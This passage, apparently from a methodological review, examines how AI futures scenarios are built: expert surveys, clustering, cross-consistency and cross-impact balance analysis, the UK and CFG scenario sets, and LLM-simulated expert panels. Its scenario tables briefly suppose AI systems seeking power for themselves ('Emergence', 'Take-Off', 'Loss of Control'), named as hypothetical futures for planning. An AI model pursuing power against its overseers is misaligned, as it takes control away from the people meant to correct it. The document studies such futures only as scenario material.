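Two dimensions with four conditions each give 16 combinations, and four such dimensions give 256. The number of pairs of conditions grows more slowly, from 16 to 96, so analysts usually check pairs for consistency.

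Kilian and colleagues chose 14 dimensions in three groups:

- *technological transition*: capability, takeoff speed, how widely AI spreads, the technical paradigm, possible accelerants, and the timeline
- *social and technical setting*: competition, the dominant type of risk, and the main technical safety problem
- *control*: safety techniques, who develops advanced AI, in which region, international governance, and corporate safety standards

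They report 47 conditions and 15,116,544 combinations, but these numbers don't match. Four dimensions have four conditions and ten have three, which gives 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 combinations but only 4 × 4 + 10 × 3 = 46 conditions. Their table of ratings and their list of definitions also each contain 46.

### What respondents thought in 2022

The researchers approached people at AI companies, universities, and defence and intelligence organisations, and recruited through AI alignment forums and conferences on existential risk. They received 79 surveys on how likely each condition was and 42 on how much it would affect society and security. They think fewer people completed the survey on effects because it required more speculation.

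The table shows some of the average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100. A higher impact rating means a more dangerous or destabilising effect.

| Dimension | Condition | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff | Fast | 88 | 45 |
| Takeoff | Moderate, uncontrolled | 60 | 55 |
| Takeoff | Moderate, competitive | 50 | 55 |
| Takeoff | Slow | 20 | 33 |
| Timeline | Under 20 years | 78 | 42 |
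| Timeline | 20 to 40 years | 59 | 66 |
| Timeline | Over 40 years | 34 | 43 |
| Competition | Arms race | 86 | 67 |
| Competition | Cooperation | 13 | 37 |
| Region | US or Western Europe | 20 | 78 |
| Region | Asia-Pacific | 66 | 54 |
| Corporate safety standards | Strong | 12 | 49 |

A fast takeoff here means that AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days. A slow one takes decades or longer. The timeline is the time until AI can do most human cognitive tasks. Respondents thought 20 to 40 years was much more likely than under 20, whereas several models in the previous section now predict that AI will automate nearly all AI research in the 2030s or earlier.

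The likelihood ratings can't be probabilities, although Kilian and colleagues sometimes write them as percentages. The ratings for the three timelines add up to 151, and those for the four takeoff speeds add up to 188. The totals exceed 100 partly because respondents were instructed to judge each condition independently, with the connections between conditions left for later. The definitions also overlap, since one timeline ends in 2040 and the next begins in 2035.

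Averages can also hide disagreement between groups of experts. An average rating of 45 for fast takeoff could mean that everyone chose 45, or that half chose 5 and half chose 85. Large splits occur among AI experts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey on whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematics problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the likelihood at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%.

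### From ratings to four scenarios

Kilian and colleagues turned the ratings into scenarios in five steps.

1. They averaged the ratings for each condition over all respondents.
2. They combined the conditions in pairs and averaged again. Human-level AI had an impact of 74 and a likelihood of 51, and a competitive takeoff had 50 and 55. The pair therefore received an impact of about 60 and a likelihood of 53.
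3. They calculated correlations between dimensions and between conditions, and drew a network that linked the strongly correlated ones.
4. They ran k-means on 1,120 pairs, so that pairs with similar ratings fell into the same cluster. The researchers chose the number of clusters, four.
5. They matched conditions to the clusters in which they scored highest, and wrote a story for each cluster.

The figure of 1,120 pairs is puzzling, because 46 conditions form only 981 pairs across different dimensions. The survey also asked about three speculative kinds of superintelligence, such as one that emerges from the internet, and these appear in the network. Treating them as a fifteenth dimension gives 1,119 pairs, one short of the reported figure, so the researchers probably included them. If so, the step that should have removed inconsistent pairs removed almost no pairs except those within the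 same dimension.

| Scenario | Main conditions | Arrival of advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Slow takeoff, low capability, wide access, countries turning inward, misuse as the main risk | After about 2062 |
| Accelerating Change | Moderate competitive takeoff, powerful technology monopolies, institutions unable to keep up | About 2042 to 2062 |
| Shadow Intelligent Networks | Many interacting AI systems spread across networks, with goals that are hard to align | About 2042 to 2062 |
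| Emergence | Fast takeoff outside the West, an arms race, development inside one company or government program, power-seeking AI | Before 2042 |

Kilian and colleagues describe Balancing Act as moderately likely with low impact, and Emergence as somewhat unlikely with very high impact. They consider Accelerating Change one of the more plausible futures. Shadow Intelligent Networks draws on Eric Drexler's idea that advanced AI might consist of many specialised services rather than one general agent.

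### Why similar pairs need not share a future

In the earlier examples of clustering, each case was a complete model run with its own outcome. A pair of conditions, by contrast, fixes only two of the 14 dimensions. For example, fast takeoff combined with development by a single organisation appears in 1,259,712 full combinations, some with strong international governance and others with none.

Pairs can also have similar ratings but contradict each other. Fast takeoff with strong corporate safety standards has an average impact of 50 and an average likelihood of 47, while slow takeoff with an arms race has 53 and 50. K-means could easily put these two pairs in one cluster, even though no future can have both a fast and a slow takeoff. Their ratings are similar only because in each pair an alarming condition offsets a reassuring one.

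Averaging two ratings can also overstate the likelihood of a pair, because two things can't happen together more often than the less likely one happens at all. If the ratings for human-level AI and a competitive takeoff were probabilities, the chance of both would be at most 51%, but their average is 53. The chance of both could be as low as 6%, and would be 28% if the two were independent. Ratings of single conditions aren't enough to determine where in that range it falls.

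The pair scores aren't reliable even as a rough ranking. Fast takeoff scores 44 when paired with a timeline of over 40 years and 43.5 when paired with one of under 20 years. Yet Kilian and colleagues report a strong negative correlation between fast takeoff and the longer timeline. Averaging doesn't account for that correlation, so the pair that seems to fit together worse gets the higher score.

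Step 5 prevents some contradictions, because the researchers assembled each story from compatible conditions. But they relied on the ratings to decide which conditions belonged together, and they describe the four clusters as running from lowest scores to highest. This probably explains why Emergence takes place outside the West. Respondents rated development in the Asia-Pacific region as having a much higher impact than development in the US or Western Europe, which put it in the same cluster as the other high-impact conditions. Nobody asked them whether a fast takeoff was more likely there, and they thought the West was more likely to develop advanced AI first.

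Scenario discovery can't fix this. The impact ratings cover one condition at a time, and no model or expert estimated the outcome of a full combination of conditions, so an analyst has no cases of interest to search for.

### Correlation between respondents

Kilian and colleagues report their strongest correlation, 0.994, between the dominant type of risk and the main technical safety problem. They also report correlations of 0.993 between competition and the identity of the developer, and about −0.9 between accelerants and international governance. Their method of calculating these figures makes them doubtful evidence that parts of the future are closely linked.

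To get a score for a dimension, they averaged the scores of its conditions. For the timeline, this means averaging the ratings for under 20 years, 20 to 40 years and over 40 years. Suppose a respondent had given three probabilities that added up to 100%. Her average would be 33.3% whatever she believed about timelines, and so would everyone else's, leaving nothing to correlate. The likelihood averages for the timeline vary only because the ratings don't add up to 100. They measure how readily someone gives high ratings, and say nothing about whether she expects AI soon or late. (The averages are more informative for dimensions whose conditions can occur together, such as different types of risk.)

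If some people give high ratings to everything, unrelated dimensions will be correlated. Averaging strengthens the effect because it cancels out much of what is specific to each condition. For example, if every pair of ratings has a correlation of 0.5, averages of three ratings from each of two dimensions have a correlation of 0.75. Reaching 0.994 this way would require single ratings to have a correlation of about 0.98, which seems too high for dozens of people answering separately. The researchers don't specify which data points they correlated, and they may have used a few heavily averaged ones.

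A correlation between respondents' ratings, however carefully calculated, would not show that the events themselves are correlated. Suppose half of the respondents put the chance of a fast takeoff at 20% and of development by a single organisation at 30%, and the other half say 60% and 70%. The correlation across respondents is 1, but each respondent could believe that the two events are independent, so that learning whether one happened would not change their estimate of the other.

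Such a pattern is still informative. An analyst who thinks each camp equally likely to be right should treat the events as somewhat dependent, because a fast takeoff would be evidence for the second camp. The correlation between the events would then be about 0.16, far below 1. Events can also be dependent when their ratings show no correlation across respondents. If everyone agreed that a fast takeoff required a sudden surplus of computing power and gave the same two ratings, there would be no variation from which to calculate a correlation.

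The network has a related problem. An algorithm divided it into two communities, which Kilian and colleagues interpret as slower or more distributed futures and faster, more centralised ones. The average impact ratings suggest a simpler description, because the split separates the alarming conditions from the reassuring ones almost perfectly. Of the 33 conditions listed with published ratings, the 16 in the first community have impact ratings from 53 to 88, and the 17 in the second have ratings from 12 to 56.

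This could happen just because people use rating scales differently. One respondent might give an arms race 95 and cooperation 5, while a more cautious one gives them 70 and 30. Across such respondents, ratings of alarming conditions correlate positively with one another and negatively with ratings of reassuring ones, even though everyone agrees which conditions are alarming and which are reassuring. Kilian and colleagues found that respondents with only basic knowledge gave much more variable ratings, and suggested that newcomers find extreme values more appealing. The communities may also reflect real schools of thought, but the published averages aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

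### How far exploration answers the criticism

Kilian and colleagues say they aimed to outline a range of plausible futures rather than predict a particular path. They discuss the poor record of AI predictions and the biases of expert judgement. They also acknowledge that some conditions depend on others and that several are not mutually exclusive, which had worried some participants.

This is a good defence of the four stories as prompts for discussion. A group that had considered only a single superintelligent system could learn something from Shadow Intelligent Networks, whether or not k-means was a sound way to arrive at it. The list of dimensions is also useful for checking what a model of AI progress leaves out.

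The defence doesn't cover all of the study's claims. The researchers claim that their four scenarios "span the universe of plausible futures", which would be hard to show when there are 15 million combinations. They also infer from the correlations that a change in one condition could affect another. This causal claim needs evidence about the world, even if nobody uses it to make a forecast.

### Asking experts about conditions directly

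A survey can instead ask how the answer to one question would change the answer to another. Three judgements determine the joint distribution of two events A and B: the probability of A, the probability of B if A happens, and the probability of B if A doesn't happen.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, used expert judgements to find informative questions about AI risk. They interviewed three superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions) and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each interviewee named events that would substantially change their estimate of the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100. The researchers turned these events into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if the event did or did not occur.

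The researchers scored each question by how much its answer was expected to change a forecaster's mind, so an event scored low if it was uninformative or very unlikely. Among questions with answers due by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting websites. But eight forecasters is a small sample, and they had to estimate small probabilities over long periods. Each forecast also links only one event to extinction, so the forecasts don't show how the 75 events depend on one another. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has since opened four of these conditional questions to the public.

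Other researchers have asked experts to make forecasts under different policy assumptions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, 214 of whom completed all three rounds. The experts estimated the probability of different levels of harm from each risk over five years, first assuming that organisations add no AI-specific safeguards and then assuming practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Comparing the two sets of estimates shows how much difference the experts expect these efforts to make. But they judged each risk separately, so their estimates don't show which risks would occur together.

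The most detailed of these surveys concerns the economy. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, collected forecasts between October 2025 and February 2026 from 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents took eight hours on average. They gave probabilities for three levels of AI capability by 2030:

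- *slow*: AI is a capable assistant, able to do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- *moderate*: AI can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- *rapid*: AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks.

They then forecast economic outcomes both overall and under each scenario. Economists gave the slow scenario an average probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Their median forecasts of annual US economic growth for 2025–2029 were 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3% respectively, and 2.5% overall. For 2050, they expected 59.2% of adults to be in the labour force after slow progress and 55.0% after rapid progress.

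Because the scenario probabilities have to add up to 100%, the answers can be checked in ways that the 2022 ratings cannot. Weighting the three growth forecasts by the average probabilities gives about 2.5%, the same as the overall forecast. This is reassuring, since medians don't have to agree. Karger and colleagues also checked each person's answers for contradictions and let respondents revise them, but some contradictions remained. When the researchers fitted probability distributions to the economists' answers, between 11% and 21% of the results were incoherent, depending on the question, and they left these out of their analysis of disagreement.

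In that analysis, differences between economists about what would happen within a given scenario made up 16.1% of the total variance in forecasts of growth up to 2030, while differences about which scenario would occur made up only 0.3%. Most of the rest was individual economists' own uncertainty. Two economists with the same view of AI progress may therefore disagree a good deal about its effects, and clustering by expected progress alone would put them together.

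These percentages don't fully separate disagreement about economics from disagreement about AI. Each scenario combines software and robotics, so two people who assume "rapid" progress may have different technologies in mind, and some of their apparent disagreement about economics could be about AI. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect is small, because respondents interpreted the scenarios similarly in their written explanations. The sample may also be unrepresentative, since only 147 of the 4,866 experts they contacted completed the survey. They reweighted the economists by experience and region, but this can't correct for every difference between those who responded and those who didn't.

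Each published median is the middle of a separate list of answers, so the medians together may not describe a future that any one economist expects. For 2050 under rapid progress, the economists' medians are 3.5% growth, 55% of adults in the labour force, and 80% of wealth held by the richest tenth of households. An analyst looking for coherent views could instead treat each economist's full set of answers as a single data point and cluster the economists. Each cluster would then be a group of economists with similar views, and its medoid would be a set of forecasts that one of them actually made.

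## Choosing combinations by judged consistency

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey asked experts how likely each condition was, but not whether two conditions could occur in the same future. Two older methods address that question. *Cross-consistency assessment* removes every combination that contains an incompatible pair. *Cross-impact balance analysis* scores how strongly each condition promotes or hinders the others, then keeps the combinations whose conditions support one another. Neither method needs a simulation model, so analysts can apply them to governance and rivalry between states.

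### Removing incompatible pairs

Cross-consistency assessment is the second half of general morphological analysis. After a group has listed its inputs and their conditions, it judges whether each pair of conditions from different inputs can coexist. In *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, Ritchey (2015) has groups mark each pair as possible, possible but doubtful, or impossible. Each impossible pair rules out every combination that contains it.

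Checking pairs of conditions takes much less work than checking whole combinations. Ritchey's model of how well Swedish rescue services were prepared for accidents with hazardous materials had five inputs and 768 combinations, but only 144 pairs to check. When two inputs have four conditions each, ruling out one pairing of their conditions removes 48 combinations.

Groups rule out pairs for different reasons. In a study of Swedish bomb shelters, "only largest cities" logically contradicted "all get same shelter quality". In a study of disasters, the group ruled out preventing earthquakes because it isn't possible with present knowledge. In the rescue study, the fire chiefs objected to supplying specialised equipment without training because it is bad policy, though possible.

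Forecasters need to be careful with normative constraints. A group designing a rescue service can refuse to consider a bad arrangement, but a bad future may happen even if forecasters exclude it from their scenarios. Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, advises analysts to use these constraints with care and to label them clearly.

Groups can also easily rule out too much. Suppose a group decides that scarce chips are incompatible with fast compute growth but compatible with moderate growth, and that moderate growth is compatible with a short takeoff. If it then rules out scarce chips with a short takeoff because scarce chips slow everything down, it excludes a future with scarce chips, moderate growth and a short takeoff, which its own judgements about compute allow. Ritchey therefore tells groups to ask whether the connection between each pair of inputs is direct.

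Checking pairs can also miss a conflict among three conditions. A company can afford any two of three projects that each take 40% of its budget, but not all three.

According to Ritchey, between 1% and 10% of combinations usually survive. Models of the distant future often keep many more, because distant developments are hard to rule out with confidence. AI forecasters should probably expect the same, and would then need another way to choose among the remaining combinations.

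### Adding up support and opposition

Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle published cross-impact balance analysis in 2006. The method originated at ZIRIUS, a research centre in Stuttgart. The centre's web page, *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, recommends such methods for topics where knowledge is only qualitative but the connections are too complex to work out in one's head. Most users study energy, climate and sustainability.

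Experts score how much each condition of one input promotes or hinders each condition of another, often on a scale from −3 to +3. Unlike cross-consistency assessment, the method has a direction, so the effect of compute on governance gets a separate score from the effect of governance on compute. The total support for condition *l* of input *j* is

Sⱼ(l) = sum over all other inputs i of c(zᵢ → l)

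where zᵢ is the condition chosen for input *i* and c(zᵢ → l) is the score for its effect on *l*. A combination is *consistent* if every chosen condition has at least as much support as any alternative for the same input. Ties are allowed.

This invented example has three inputs, each with two conditions. Positive scores favour fast compute growth, fast takeoff or strong governance, and the opposite condition gets the same score with the sign reversed.

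| Condition | Effect on compute | Effect on takeoff | Effect on governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast compute | – | +2 | −1 |
| Slow compute | – | −2 | +1 |
| Fast takeoff | +1 | – | −2 |
| Slow takeoff | 0 | – | +1 |
| Strong governance | −2 | −1 | – |
| Weak governance | +1 | +1 | – |

The combination of fast compute, fast takeoff and strong governance fails because fast takeoff and strong governance together support slow compute more than fast compute. Fast takeoff adds 1 to the support for fast compute and strong governance subtracts 2, for a total of −1, compared with +1 for slow compute. The next table shows the calculation for all eight combinations.

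| Compute | Takeoff | Governance | Support for fast compute | Support for fast takeoff | Support for strong governance | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Fast | Strong | −1 | +1 | −3 | No |
| Fast | Fast | Weak | +2 | +3 | −3 | Yes |
| Fast | Slow | Strong | −2 | +1 | 0 | No |
| Fast | Slow | Weak | +1 | +3 | 0 | No |
| Slow | Fast | Strong | −1 | −3 | −1 | No |
| Slow | Fast | Weak | +2 | −1 | −1 | No |
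| Slow | Slow | Strong | −2 | −3 | +2 | Yes |
| Slow | Slow | Weak | +1 | −1 | +2 | No |

The only combinations that pass are fast compute with fast takeoff under weak governance, and slow compute with slow takeoff under strong governance. A group that ruled out only impossible pairs might well have kept all eight. Fast compute with a slow takeoff, for example, seems odd but not impossible.

Independent sampling would give each of the eight combinations an equal share of the ensemble and miss how the conditions in the two survivors support one another. Sampling with a correlation would capture some of this, but a correlation gives each pair a single number with no direction. Judged scores are set separately for each direction, so an analyst can question either one. In the example, strong governance holds compute back with a score of 2, while fast compute weakens governance with a score of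 only 1.

### How much depends on one score

The score of −2 for the effect of fast takeoff on governance is based on the assumption that governments can't keep up. Fast takeoff might instead alarm them into acting, as some of the incidents of 2026 suggest. Changing the score to +2 gives strong governance a support of +1 in the fast-fast-weak combination, which is then no longer consistent. None of the other rejected combinations becomes consistent, so only slow-slow-strong is left. Changing one judgment, on a question with little evidence, therefore removes the dangerous future from the list.

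The result does not depend on the exact score, because fast-fast-weak remains consistent at any score up to +1, where strong and weak governance tie. But experts who disagree about the sign of an effect could easily give scores four points apart, so it would be better to run the analysis once for each group than to average their scores.

An analyst can also vary all the scores at once. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, attach a confidence level to each score and draw random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 for the most confident judgements and 1.5 for the least. If all twelve scores in the example had normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1.5 and no upper or lower limit, fast-fast-weak would pass in about 70% of draws and slow-slow-strong in about 63%. These figures measure how much each result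 depends on the exact scores, not how likely either future is.

### Futures that do not settle

The method doesn't assign probabilities. Two combinations judged consistent aren't necessarily equally likely, and a rejected combination may be more likely than either. Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)*, a short explanation of the method, describes it as a way to identify possible stable futures, but AI policy may have to deal with unstable ones.

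The standard procedure for following an inconsistent combination, as Ross and Ross describe it, is to switch every input at once to the condition with the most support, and repeat. Either the combination settles or it goes round in a cycle. With the original scores, and if tied conditions stay as they are, fast compute with slow takeoff and strong governance never settles:

1. Strong governance slows compute, while the fast compute already in place speeds up takeoff.
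2. Fast takeoff weakens governance, while slow compute slows takeoff again.
3. Weak governance lets compute speed up, and the slow takeoff allows governance to recover, which restores the starting combination.

Three of the eight combinations belong to this cycle, and a list of consistent futures would include none of them. A world that alternates between crackdowns and races seems plausible, but the cycle depends on all three inputs changing together. If compute changed first, the same starting combination would lead directly to slow-slow-strong.

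Four of the eight starting points end at fast-fast-weak. Only one ends at slow-slow-strong, and it also starts there. Like a cluster's share of runs, these counts aren't probabilities.

Even a combination that settles may pass through others that matter. With the changed score of +2, fast-fast-weak moves to fast-fast-strong, then to slow-fast-strong, then to slow-slow-strong. The steps don't represent lengths of time, so the method can't be used to estimate how long a government would spend in the first two or three combinations, when most of the damage might occur. Judged consistency is therefore a reasonable way to choose which futures to write about, but a poor reason to delete the rest from an ensemble. An analyst can keep the rejected combinations, label them as rejected, and still test policies against them.

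### Two recent sets of AI scenarios

Two groups have built scenarios about AI using the simpler form of judged consistency, which removes incompatible combinations. Both left the final choice to people.

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates a set from 2023. For the 2023 set, officials and more than 70 experts chose five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. They checked each outcome for consistency with every other, which left 13 combinations. Experts then voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative.

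The Government Office for Science says the update uses the same methodology. The update's six uncertainties are capability, distribution and access to models, security, adoption, labour displacement, and global cooperation. Labour displacement used to be part of adoption, but reviewers' comments led the team to separate how widely people use AI from what it does to jobs. Each scenario gets a score from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty. For example, "Slow Burn" scores 1 for capability and 4 for security.

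The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) began with 25 candidate drivers and kept nine, chosen to be as causally independent of one another as possible. Each is a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can speed up the whole process of AI research at least threefold. CFG dropped job losses because they follow largely from what AI can do, whereas the UK team treated them as a separate uncertainty. CFG also dropped a very sudden takeoff, reasoning that it mostly affects the chance of misalignment.

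Nine yes-or-no questions give 512 combinations. CFG's researchers discussed the answers in pairs and triplets and published four exclusions:

- a US–China arms race without automated AI research, which they found unrealistic
- a developer at least a year ahead of all others, together with a narrow American lead over China and no international agreement
- unsolved alignment without automated AI research, because misalignment would then be a less critical concern
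- powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, without large-scale misuse

CFG says it left out the last combination because misuse is more relevant to policymakers and it wanted a manageable number of scenarios, "not because it is unlikely". This is a sensible editorial decision, but it wasn't based on consistency.

The four exclusions alone leave 210 of the 512 combinations. CFG reached its initial ten or so storylines by grouping similar combinations and deciding which ones a reader had to see, so most of the selection came from judgements of similarity and relevance.

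Writing the exclusions as a computer program might have caught some mistakes. The published code for the open-weight exclusion refers to futures where safeguards against misuse fail. CFG meant to keep those futures, but a program using the published codes would delete them. The explanation of the second exclusion describes a narrow American lead as at least a year, but CFG defines it as less than a year.

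### Why the same outcomes recur

CFG's final set has five scenarios with two endings each. Several resemble the UK scenarios, at least roughly.

| Shared theme | Government Office for Science | CFG |
|---|---|---|
| Progress slows and disruption is limited | Slow Burn | A Bright Winter |
| Progress slows but misuse spreads | Open Frontier | Decentralised Mayhem |
| A few companies gain most of the power or profit | Transformation Economy | Silicon Blackmail |
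| Countries agree on common rules | Augmented Growth | Licensed Utopia |
| AI systems seek power for themselves | Take-Off | Loss of Control |

This agreement could suggest that the two teams independently found the main possibilities, and some of it may well reflect evidence. Both teams consulted widely and allowed for a slowdown because chips, power and data could run short. The UK team also rewrote its entire evidence base for the update.

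But the two sets aren't independent. CFG cites the earlier UK scenarios to support its choice of method. Its reviewers included Tom Davidson, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who worked on the takeoff models described earlier. CFG took upper limits for training compute from Epoch AI and *AI 2027*, and the UK team also used data from Epoch AI, as well as from METR. An error in a shared source could appear in both sets.

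Other patterns come from how the teams set up their inputs. One of the UK report's key findings is that AI capabilities will continue to increase. This must be true in all five scenarios, because even the lowest capability score represents systems substantially more capable than today's. Strategic competition also continues in every scenario, because even the highest score for global cooperation includes it. These assumptions may be sound, but the evidence for them is in the research behind the scales, and their presence in all five scenarios is not additional evidence.

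The scenarios also leave out policy intervention by the UK government, so that departments can use them to test policies. The omission suits that purpose, but it makes unchecked harms more common than they would be in a forecast. The UK team generally assumed that more capable AI leads to wider adoption, though it acknowledged that law, culture or restricted access could prevent this.

CFG's open-weight exclusion has a similar effect. Both sets contain a future in which powerful open models lead to widespread misuse. But CFG ruled out the alternative in advance, so its agreement with "Open Frontier" is not evidence that open models lead to such misuse.

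The same caution applies to numbers added after the stories were written. CFG assumes that the largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in its "Plateau" scenario, 3-fold in "Big AI", 3.25-fold in "Diplomacy" and "Arms Race", and 3.5-fold in "Take-off". CFG chose these rates to match the stories, so the positive correlation between compute growth and takeoff across the five scenarios only reflects that choice.

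One episode suggests that outside experts can help find such assumptions. CFG originally assumed that a government-backed arms race would lead to acute conflict. Outside experts argued that countries might avoid a direct clash and settle into a long rivalry, so CFG wrote two endings, "Hot War" and "Multipolar World". Without that objection, war would have looked like a consequence of the arms race, when CFG had simply assumed it.

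Teams could make this check routine by publishing every combination that survived the consistency test along with the few they chose. In the original UK exercise, a pattern in all 13 surviving combinations would follow from the inputs and the exclusions, while one that appeared only in the final five would come from the vote. Neither result would show how likely the pattern is, and both teams declined to estimate the likelihood of their scenarios.

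### Letting an AI system make the judgements

Cross-impact balances would make a team's assumptions easier to inspect, but they require many scores. Ross and Ross used 15 inputs with three conditions each, which takes 1,890 scores, or 63 hours of discussion at two minutes per score. They had one language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, play a panel of five experts who argued over every judgement and then agreed on a score. Their subject was Germany's energy transition up to 2050, so the study tests the procedure but provides no evidence about AI futures.

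The simulated panel chose the inputs and conditions as well as the scores. The researchers then ran 10,000 simulations in five-year steps, with random shocks and random errors in the scores. Two more simulated panels picked one pathway and turned it into numbers for energy models. In that pathway, Germany moves towards net-zero emissions with only a limited role for hydrogen.

The procedure produces a complete, usable analysis. The team kept more than 250,000 words of transcripts, so someone who doubts a score can look up the argument for it, which is rarely possible with a human workshop. Ross and Ross claim that a new set of scenarios could take days instead of months. They also simulated pathways through time, which partly addresses the need to include transitional futures, but they acknowledge that the method still can't represent a sudden break in how the system works.

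It is unclear how good the judgements are, because the paper had not been peer-reviewed and doesn't compare the simulated panel's scores with those of human experts. One model played all five experts, so their disagreements may be less varied than they look, and a gap in the model's knowledge would affect the whole panel. Ross and Ross mention that different models could play different experts, though this would help only to the extent that the models' errors differ.

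Some of the results also came from the instructions. The researchers told the selecting panel to prefer pathways that reach net zero by 2050, so its choice of one is weak evidence of where Germany is heading. In the chosen pathway, climate policy becomes stricter in 2045 because the first panel had made policy an input that changes at random between periods, but a reader of the finished story could easily mistake that date for a finding.

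A language model asked about AI futures would probably have been trained on many of the published scenarios, and might repeat their shared assumptions with new arguments. A useful trial would give human experts and several different models the same inputs, collect their scores separately, and compare which combinations remain under each set of scores. The three-input example would be a good place to start because it needs only twelve scores, and the sign of one of them can determine whether the dangerous future stays on the list.

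## Whether discovered scenarios help people decide

Coverage, density and consistency measure how well a box describes an ensemble, not whether reading it helps someone make a better decision. Even a very accurate box may be too complicated to follow or depend on conditions that the reader can neither influence nor observe.

Forecasting has the same gap between accuracy and usefulness. *The Forecast Trap* uses a classic fisheries management example to show that choosing the model with the most accurate and precise forecasts can lead to clearly worse real-world outcomes. Testing usefulness takes experiments with people, and few researchers have run them. Steinmann and colleagues note that there is little work on evaluating scenarios after analysts have generated them.

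### Which boxes people prefer

Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, ran two behavioural experiments and interviewed experts to learn how users judge scenario discovery. Some of the scenarios in the experiments were boxes on rotated axes, where each axis is a weighted sum of inputs. Rotating the axes made the scenarios both more accurate and simpler, but participants valued these gains mainly when the combined inputs were conceptually similar.

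For AI, an axis that combines growth in compute with growth in spending would probably be easy to understand, since both describe how fast companies are investing. An axis that subtracts the strength of an international treaty from compute growth would be harder to understand. If both inputs run from 0 to 1, growth of 0.9 under a treaty of strength 0.6 gets the same score as growth of 0.4 under a treaty of strength 0.1. Those two futures may be equally dangerous in a model, but a diplomat would want to discuss them separately.

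The rule *g* + *s* − *v* > 1 fits the three-input model perfectly, but it mixes governance with technology, so users might well reject it. Combining only compute growth and takeoff speed looks like a better compromise, since it still doubles the coverage that a box with perfect density can reach. But even a readable axis can hide information a policymaker needs. For example, a ban on chip exports acts on compute and may leave spending unchanged, so she would still have to see compute and spending separately.

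In the interviews, experts found scenarios from qualitative methods easier to understand and most useful for scoping, or deciding what a problem includes. They thought the quantitative scenarios contained more relevant information and were more useful for understanding trade-offs and choosing between options. A team working on AI policy could therefore start with written stories like those from the Centre for Future Generations, then use the boxes from scenario discovery when it compares specific policies.

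These are all opinions about usefulness, and people can prefer a display that doesn't improve their decisions. Robert Lempert, who helped develop scenario discovery, was one of the study's researchers, so it would be good for an independent team to repeat it.

### Scenarios compared with forecasts

Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, studied people's choices by asking them to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, given several objectives and a lot of uncertainty. Participants explored possible futures and policies on a computer dashboard. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a version that presented either scenarios or forecasts, and only the forecast version gave probabilities.

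Andrew Parker, who worked on both studies, described the design in a talk that Maven's Notebook reported in *Considering the Role of Individual Cognition When Using Scenarios* (2023). Participants could explore 18 of the 79 possible combinations of policies, all with relatively high expected value. The researchers had designed five of the 18 to perform well across a wide range of futures, so someone picking at random would choose one of these robust strategies 28% of the time.

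Both groups explored the options in similar ways and were equally good at finding strategies with high expected value. But the scenario group chose robust strategies significantly more often, which Gong and colleagues attribute largely to its members' attention to worst-case futures. People in the forecast group were more likely to agree that they had imagined a single future and planned for it, even though only they had been given probabilities.

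According to Columbia University, where some of the work took place, the project set out to test the more ambitious hypothesis that scenarios would help people restructure a decision by designing additional and adaptive options. The two groups explored similarly, so the results offer at best weak support for that hypothesis. This matters for Robust Decision Making, which relies on participants coming up with a better plan after seeing where the current one fails.

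It is also unclear whether the scenario group decided better. Suppose a government is choosing between two AI policies, and the dangerous box combines fast compute growth, a short takeoff and weak governance. Policy A scores 90 outside the box and 0 inside it. Policy B scores 75 outside and 60 inside. Someone who focuses on the worst case will pick B however unlikely the box is, but B has the higher expected score only if the probability of the box is above 20%. In the three-input model, that probability is 12.5% when the inputs are independent and 25% when takeoff speed always equals compute growth, so the better policy depends on the correlation. People given scenarios without probabilities would be inclined towards B in both cases.

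### Experts and other decisions

*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2015) reports three field experiments with experts in the relevant field. Contrary to earlier findings, using multiple scenarios did not raise or lower the experts' confidence overall. Their judgement of an investment changed depending on how well it did in the scenario they were considering.

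If that holds more widely, whoever chooses the scenarios has a lot of influence over the decision. Scenario discovery usually looks for futures in which a plan fails, so officials who see only those futures may reject a plan that does well in almost all others. An easy precaution is to show them both where the plan fails and where it succeeds, and to do the same for every competing plan.

People may also become cautious without seeing scenarios. Ambuehl and Thysen (2025) gave participants conflicting models of how the variables in a decision were related. Many participants readily rejected models that contradicted the data. When they couldn't identify the correct model, most chose cautiously, focusing on worst-case outcomes. Officials comparing models of AI progress will often be unable to identify the correct one, because the models disagree and there is little history to test them against.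 Adding scenarios might then change their choices less than it did in the fishery experiment.

A good story can also make a future seem more likely than it is. Parker warned in his talk about the *conjunction fallacy*, in which a combination of events feels more likely than one of those events alone. A box is a combination of conditions, so people are prone to this error when they judge how likely it is. In the three-input model with independent inputs, fast compute growth and a short takeoff (both above 0.5) occur together in 25% of cases. Adding weak governance makes the story more vivid but halves the share to 12.5%.

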